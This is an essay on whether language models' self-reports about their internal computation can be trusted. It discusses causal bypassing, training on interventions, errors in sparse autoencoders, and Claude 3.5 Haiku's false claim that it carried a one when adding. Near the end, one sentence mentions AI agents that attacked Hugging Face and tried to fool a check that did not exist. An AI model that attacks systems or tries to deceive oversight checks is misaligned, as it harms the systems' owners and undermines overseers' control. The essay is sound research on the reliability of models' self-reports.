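Training can make a model's report accurate without making it depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It can happen whenever researchers change a model and then check whether its reports change to match. For example, training GPT-4o on choices that led it to dislike high ceilings on Macbeth's behalf might also have separately trained it to *say* that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Its report would then be correct even though the preference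 played no part in producing it.

Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person could correctly report doing this without ever having noticed it. Such knowledge is fine as long as it stays true, but it may fail in a new situation where the person judges in some other way. Morris and Plunkett first thought that detecting an injected concept avoided this problem. They became less sure after a commenter pointed out that a model might claim an injection just to bring up the concept. As a harder test, they suggest telling the model that any injection will be about some other subject. A model that claims injections just to bring up the concept would then have a reason to say no.

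Training can also teach a model to report the wrong internal signal. Suppose a model's uncertainty usually rises with the length of the question. If researchers train it to report its uncertainty, it may learn to report a signal that tracks length instead, and its reports will still be right most of the time. The models' happiness ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study, which tracked the models' interest as closely as their happiness, may be an example.

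Researchers can keep a model's reports from tracking length instead of uncertainty by separating the two signals. They change the uncertainty inside the model, leave the length signal unchanged, and include such cases in the training, so that only reports that follow the uncertainty are rewarded. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. According to Rubin and colleagues, it found that accurate reports can rest on a correlated signal, and that training on interventions makes them depend on it less. The method can only separate signals that researchers have thought of and know how to change.

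*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that trained reports can depend on what they describe. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. They based the target explanations on the model's behavior before this training. They also trained the model to keep behaving as before, but its behavior still shifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it was learning no longer matched its behavior.

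On new questions where Qwen's old and new behavior called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time. A model that had only memorized explanations would have kept giving the outdated ones. On two other tasks, the match rate was 82 percent for judging who was in the wrong in Reddit stories and 63 percent for deciding whether to refuse requests. The effect reversed when the researchers left out the training that held the behavior steady.

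The training might instead have pulled the behavior toward the explanations. To check whether explanations also follow behavior changes from another source, Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer nonsense questions, with no explanations attached. The model then correctly explained its new behavior on these questions 90.5 percent of the time, whereas a model without the nonsense training could predict that behavior only at chance. They also swapped activations between prompts, and the swaps that changed an answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model whose behavior they hadn't held steady.

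These explanations seem to depend on the behavior they describe. But Qwen might produce them by working out its answer with and without the hint, which would reveal what influenced the answer but not the steps in between. Each model was also trained on only one task of this kind.

### When the answer key comes from a tool

Training a model to report on its own reasoning requires a source of correct answers. If that source is an interpretability tool, the model can learn the tool's mistakes too.

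Suppose a tool labels whether a model carried a one in each of 100 sums, and 90 of its labels are correct. A model that learns to copy the tool's labels, including the mistakes, will agree with the tool on all 100 sums but be right about only 90. A model that learns to consult its own computation, and is right about all 100, will agree with the tool on only 90. Grading the models by their agreement with the tool therefore gives the less accurate one the higher score.

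The imitator's agreement with the tool also adds no evidence. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the model carried, its finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises a reader's confidence in that finding from 50 to 90 percent. A report that always repeats the finding leaves that confidence at 90 percent. If an equally reliable report agreed with the tool but made its mistakes independently, it would multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, or nearly 99 percent.

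Something similar could affect the feature descriptions in Li and colleagues' study, which came from an automatic labeling method. They also scored descriptions by how well a separate model could use them to predict when the feature would be active. The trained explainer scored 45.1 and the labels it was trained on scored 43.3, so training may have smoothed out some of the labels' errors. But the separate model was trained on labels of the same kind, so it may miss the same things the labels do.

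Random errors in the training explanations do less harm than a tool's regular errors, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. Guo and colleagues replaced some of the correct explanations with random wrong ones. Qwen's explanations still followed its own behavior when 30 percent had been replaced, but not when 40 percent had. By contrast, the tool that traced 36 + 59 can't show why the network moves information from one word to another, so a model trained on its graphs would learn to leave that out every time.

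Researchers can avoid part of the problem by taking the correct answers from experiments on behavior, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the models' choices. For example, researchers can rerun a prompt without its hint and record whether the answer changes, without interpreting the model's internals. Such experiments may not be able to answer questions about internal steps. In that case, the method that grades the reports should at least differ from the one that trained them. Li and colleagues themselves say that people must always check such explanations by more rigorous means when the stakes are high.

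### Informed or rehearsed?

A model can score well by repeating whatever answer training has rewarded, even when the answer key is perfect. Suppose a model uses two paths to add in 90 of 100 test sums and carries in the other 10. If it always says "two paths", it gets 90 right. It would also get 90 right if it reported each method correctly nine times out of ten, with 81 correct reports from the first group and 9 from the second.

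The two models have equal scores, but only the second model's reports are informative. The first model outputs "two paths" whichever method it used, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who knows how common the two methods are remains 90 percent confident that it used two paths. The same report from the second model has a ratio of 9 and raises that confidence to almost 99 percent. If the second model reports that it carried, which the first never does, the reader's confidence that it carried should rise from 10 percent to 50 percent.

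Testing on equal numbers of each kind of sum would expose the first model, whose reports would be right only half the time, but not a model that had learned to guess its method from the sum. A model could do this if, for instance, it carried only with long numbers. Belinda Li gives a simpler example of a guessable answer. Anybody asked which words in "Paris is the capital of" matter most to a model would pick "Paris" over "the", so a model needs no self-knowledge to answer correctly.

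The remedy is to change the model's method while keeping the sum the same, as in the test that suppresses one of the model's paths. Researchers could train the model on some of these interventions and test it on held-out ones, either at other layers or of another type, such as swapping activations instead of suppressing them. Training on varied interventions should help. In Hahami and colleagues' study, the smallest model reached 60.6 percent when the training injections came at random layers, but only 28.2 percent when they always came at the same layer. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a related test, in which a network learns from interventions on itself and must then predict the results of new ones.

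The researchers should also leave whole kinds of internal state out of the training. For example, they might train the model to report the weights behind its choices, the effects of hints and the location of injections, and then ask it how it does addition. The three columns on the right show what to expect from different kinds of report.

| Test | Rehearsed | Informed about the trained kind of state | Informed more generally |
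|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, no intervention | Often accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Same question, new intervention on a trained kind of state | Doesn't change | Changes to match | Changes to match |
| Same question, intervention on an untrained kind of state | Doesn't change | Doesn't reliably match | Changes to match |

The test still needs to include an outsider with the same training for comparison. The researchers should also vary the examples in the prompt while keeping the intervention fixed. Konrad did this in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* with three open models that reported on emotion-like states, and found that examples from a different intervention pulled the reports toward the wrong answers. A report that follows the examples more than the intervention would fail the test in the second row, even if it was accurate with the original prompt.

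Ferrara's trained model passed a simple version of the second test. It reported new alterations correctly, but it only had to say whether one had occurred. None of these training studies has shown a model passing the third test. Until one does, researchers have no good reason to assume that a model trained to report its preferences or the effects of hints can also report whether it carried the 1 when adding.

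## When a report and a mechanistic finding disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku reported carrying a one when it added 36 and 59, but the researchers' attribution graph of the sum contained no carry. Although the graph describes the model's internals, it isn't automatically more reliable than the report. The researchers had to make many choices to produce it, and their method can also give wrong answers.

### How interpretability findings can mislead

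Researchers can't easily explain a network neuron by neuron, so they have to divide it into more meaningful parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the assumption that every network has one correct division, the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. Which level matters most depends on what a researcher wants to predict or change.

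The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is a network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The tool that traced Haiku's sum is closely related. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports training such dictionaries on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 percent matched across runs.

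The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and that their features often break down into combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, breaks down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

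The mismatch between runs may be less serious than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old model. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they covered much the same region of the activations each time, so the runs may simply have divided that region up differently.

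Researchers also have to decide which concepts to look for. Friedman and Duede describe work on a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the pieces as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. Someone who tried only one set of labels could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model tracked the board.

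Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network contains a unique underlying explanation of its own behavior, contrary to the view that there are many equally good ways to describe it. They consider an account of the network faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own.

We can decide whether Haiku carried a one without settling this dispute. Two researchers who divide a network into different parts will still get the same result if they make the same change to it. Any good description has to predict that result, whatever parts it uses.

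### Why the two aren't on equal terms

A researcher who thinks an internal state produced an answer can test this by changing the state and seeing whether the answer changes. Asking Haiku again how it added only produces more text. An intervention could also support Haiku's report, but the evidence would then come from the intervention.

*Mental measurement and the introspective privilege* argues that outside evidence can overrule what people report about their own minds because there are often several kinds of it, including behavior, physiology and brain activity. A report that conflicts with all of them is probably mistaken. By the same reasoning, a single weak finding is not enough to overrule a report.

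Interventions can mislead too. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave open models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The cue made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the cue internally when they explained their answers.

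In the most promising case, a direction in the model's activations accounted for 95 percent of the variation in which answer the cue had named. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's next-word probabilities during the explanation more than pushing along a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels and used the same procedure to find another direction, which could no longer represent the cue. Pushing along that direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect.

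Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments haven't shown whether these models used the cue. One result in a fourth model did pass the test with scrambled labels, but the changes it compared differed in size. An intervention therefore deserves more weight than a bare report only if similar changes unrelated to the proposed mechanism don't have the same effect.

### Four explanations for a conflict

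A conflict between a model's report and an analysis of its internals has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The report is wrong | The model responds to interventions in ways that the reported method can't explain |
| The analysis is wrong or partial | Another method finds the reported step, and changing that step changes the answer |
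| They describe different levels | Each reported step matches a group of internal states, and both accounts predict the same results from interventions |
| The report is about something else | The report stays the same when researchers change how the model does the task |

The best-known interventions on Haiku's sum, 36 + 59, are weaker evidence about carrying than they seem. When the researchers suppressed the 6, Haiku answered 98. A model that carried could also have given that answer if it had treated the missing 6 as a 9, since 39 + 59 = 98. When they suppressed the 9, Haiku answered 91, which is 36 + 55, and both of these sums still need a carry.

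Measurements inside the model are more helpful. Suppressing the 6 shut down the path that computes the last digit but left the estimate of "near 92" mostly intact. If the tens digit had depended on a carry from the ones, suppressing the 6 should have disrupted that estimate too. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature itself spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, whereas losing a carry would have lowered the answer by ten.

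A clearer test would replace the 6-plus-9 feature with one for digits that don't need a carry, such as 2 plus 1. A model with Haiku's two paths should then answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3, while a model using the schoolbook method should answer 83, because the tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8 with nothing to carry.

The analysis of Haiku's sum is certainly incomplete. The researchers describe two paths in one account and three in a more detailed one, which splits the rough estimate by precision. But work on another model makes it less likely that they were wrong about the general method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a group of 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons also perform several computations in parallel, each of which leaves the answer ambiguous until the model combines them.

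Still, the tool could have missed a carry in Haiku, so it would help to test it on a model that uses one. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) points out that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a circuit that researchers propose may be only a plausible-looking artifact. Addition is easier to check because people know exact methods for it and can test a model on the sums where those methods are hardest to carry out. The paper studies models that work out each digit of the answer from a total for its own column and a value from the column to its right, which serves as a carry. If the tool that traced Haiku's sum could find the carry in one of these models, its failure to find one in Haiku would be stronger evidence that Haiku doesn't use one.

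Haiku's report is right about what it computed, but it conflicts with the graph about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. Haiku did add 36 and 59 to get 95, so its report is correct at the first level. But the carry and the two paths both belong to the second level, and the two accounts predict different answers, 83 and 93, to the same intervention. "Added the ones" roughly describes the last-digit path, but "carried the 1" doesn't describe either path.

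The remaining possibility is that Haiku was describing how people add, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested. The forum post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares a model's task to guessing how a Reddit user would finish a comment about what they see in their mind's eye. Your own mental images wouldn't matter much, except as a clue to what people are like. A model predicting human text would likewise gain little from consulting its own activations, and post-training doesn't guarantee that it will start consulting them.

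The evidence favors combining two of these explanations. Haiku's report is probably wrong about the carry, probably because the model was repeating a description of how people add. The evidence is stronger for the error than for its cause.

### How thermometers corrected one another

Researchers who compare an AI system's reports with interpretability findings have no perfect standard for judging either. The makers of early thermometers had the same problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could only find with a thermometer. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they made progress.

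People first judged temperature by bodily sensation, which is a fair guide to which of two things is hotter. The first instruments had no reliable scale and showed only whether something had become warmer or cooler. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with sensation, but then used them to correct it. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, although an instrument gives a single reading for it.

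Freezing and boiling water later provided fixed points for a numerical scale, although investigators found that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers while assuming very little about heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them.

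Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each new standard builds on an earlier, imperfect one and corrects it. Reflective equilibrium also revises its starting points, but the thermometer makers kept taking new measurements instead of only making their existing beliefs consistent.

### Treating a model as an instrument

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2009), in *First Person Data, Publicity and Self-Measurement*, proposes that people who describe their own minds act as instruments that measure themselves. The scientist reads the instrument and has to find out how well it works.

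Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, adds that a scientific method must be public, meaning different investigators can use it to answer the same question and will get the same data. Some people claim to see colored auras around others, but most people who follow their instructions see nothing, so looking for auras isn't a public method. Models' self-reports easily meet this requirement, because different researchers can ask the same model the same question many times. But Piccinini stresses that a public method can still be unreliable.

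In *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology*, Piccinini also rejects Dennett's neutrality about whether reports are true, arguing that researchers should make the most plausible assumptions they can about what a report reveals. A thermometer in direct sunlight is a poor guide to air temperature, but its reading still responds to the sunlight. Similarly, Haiku's explanation may be a poor guide to how Haiku adds but a good guide to how its training text describes addition.

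Some of Piccinini's advice doesn't carry over to models. When people contradict themselves, Piccinini recommends asking more questions and looking for other evidence, because one of the statements is probably closer to the truth. That assumption is less likely to hold for a model such as OLMo 2, which denied being conscious under one wording and affirmed it under another. Its training could have produced both answers, whatever the truth was.

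For models, researchers could begin mutual correction with states they create themselves, such as injected concepts, which would serve as fixed points. They could then follow Regnault and check each method against itself, retraining the interpretability tool from different random starting points to see which findings recur, and rewording their questions to see which reports stay the same.

If the tool and the report still disagreed, researchers would look for an intervention on which the two predict different results, such as the one that should give either 83 or 93. An answer of 83 would support Haiku's report, and researchers would then look for what the tool had missed. An answer of 93 would give them another reason to distrust Haiku's explanations of arithmetic.

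Models are a harder case than temperature for two reasons. People's sense of hot and cold was roughly right when they began to build thermometers, but nobody has shown that models' accounts of their own computation are even roughly right. And each newly trained model is both a new instrument and a new thing to measure, so calibration done on an earlier model may not apply. *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* finds problems with building up a measurement procedure the way people did for temperature, even for human introspection.

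### Where the process could go in a circle

Agreement between a model and a tool isn't independent evidence if researchers trained the model to repeat the tool's findings, or if they chose the tool because it agrees with the model. Sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations in many ways, so someone who wanted to defend Haiku's report could keep training new ones until one had a feature that looked like a carry.

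A less obvious circularity comes from how features are labeled. Researchers often have a language model write the labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labels can look plausible even for networks with random weights. The labeling model was trained on much the same arithmetic lessons as Haiku, so it might label a feature "carry the 1" for the same reason that Haiku used those words. The label and Haiku's report would then agree even if both were wrong.

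Regnault's test wouldn't expose this error, because instruments that share a fault can agree perfectly. Researchers need results that neither the label nor the report can influence, such as whether the model answers 83 or 93.

### What unreliable reports are good for

A report can suggest a question worth investigating even when it is too unreliable to settle the answer. Piccinini describes Fran, a participant in a study by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. She carried a device that beeped at random times, and she wrote down what she was experiencing just before each beep. In interviews, she said that she had up to ten mental images at once and that nothing in them seemed to stand out from a background.

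Hurlburt took these strange reports seriously enough to base a prediction on them. Most people who look at the well-known drawing of a vase that can also be two faces see it switch between the two. Hurlburt predicted that this wouldn't happen to Fran, and a test confirmed it. The test presumably still relied on what Fran said she saw, but few researchers would have thought of it without her earlier reports. Those reports also fitted her unusual behavior, such as watching three television sets at once.

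Reports from AI systems can help in the same way. Without the reasoning traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, investigators might not have guessed that the agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

Williams and colleagues recommend studying models' odd mistakes and breakdowns for clues to their mechanisms. A strange self-report can also be a clue, and may suggest a concept that researchers hadn't considered. If a model that could talk described an Othello board in terms of "my pieces" and "yours", researchers would have a reason to look for those categories as well as black and white.

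Haiku's mistaken explanation is useful for the same reason. A researcher who has read "carried the 1" has an obvious reason to try replacing 6 plus 9 with digits that don't need a carry, an experiment the attribution graph gives no particular reason to run.
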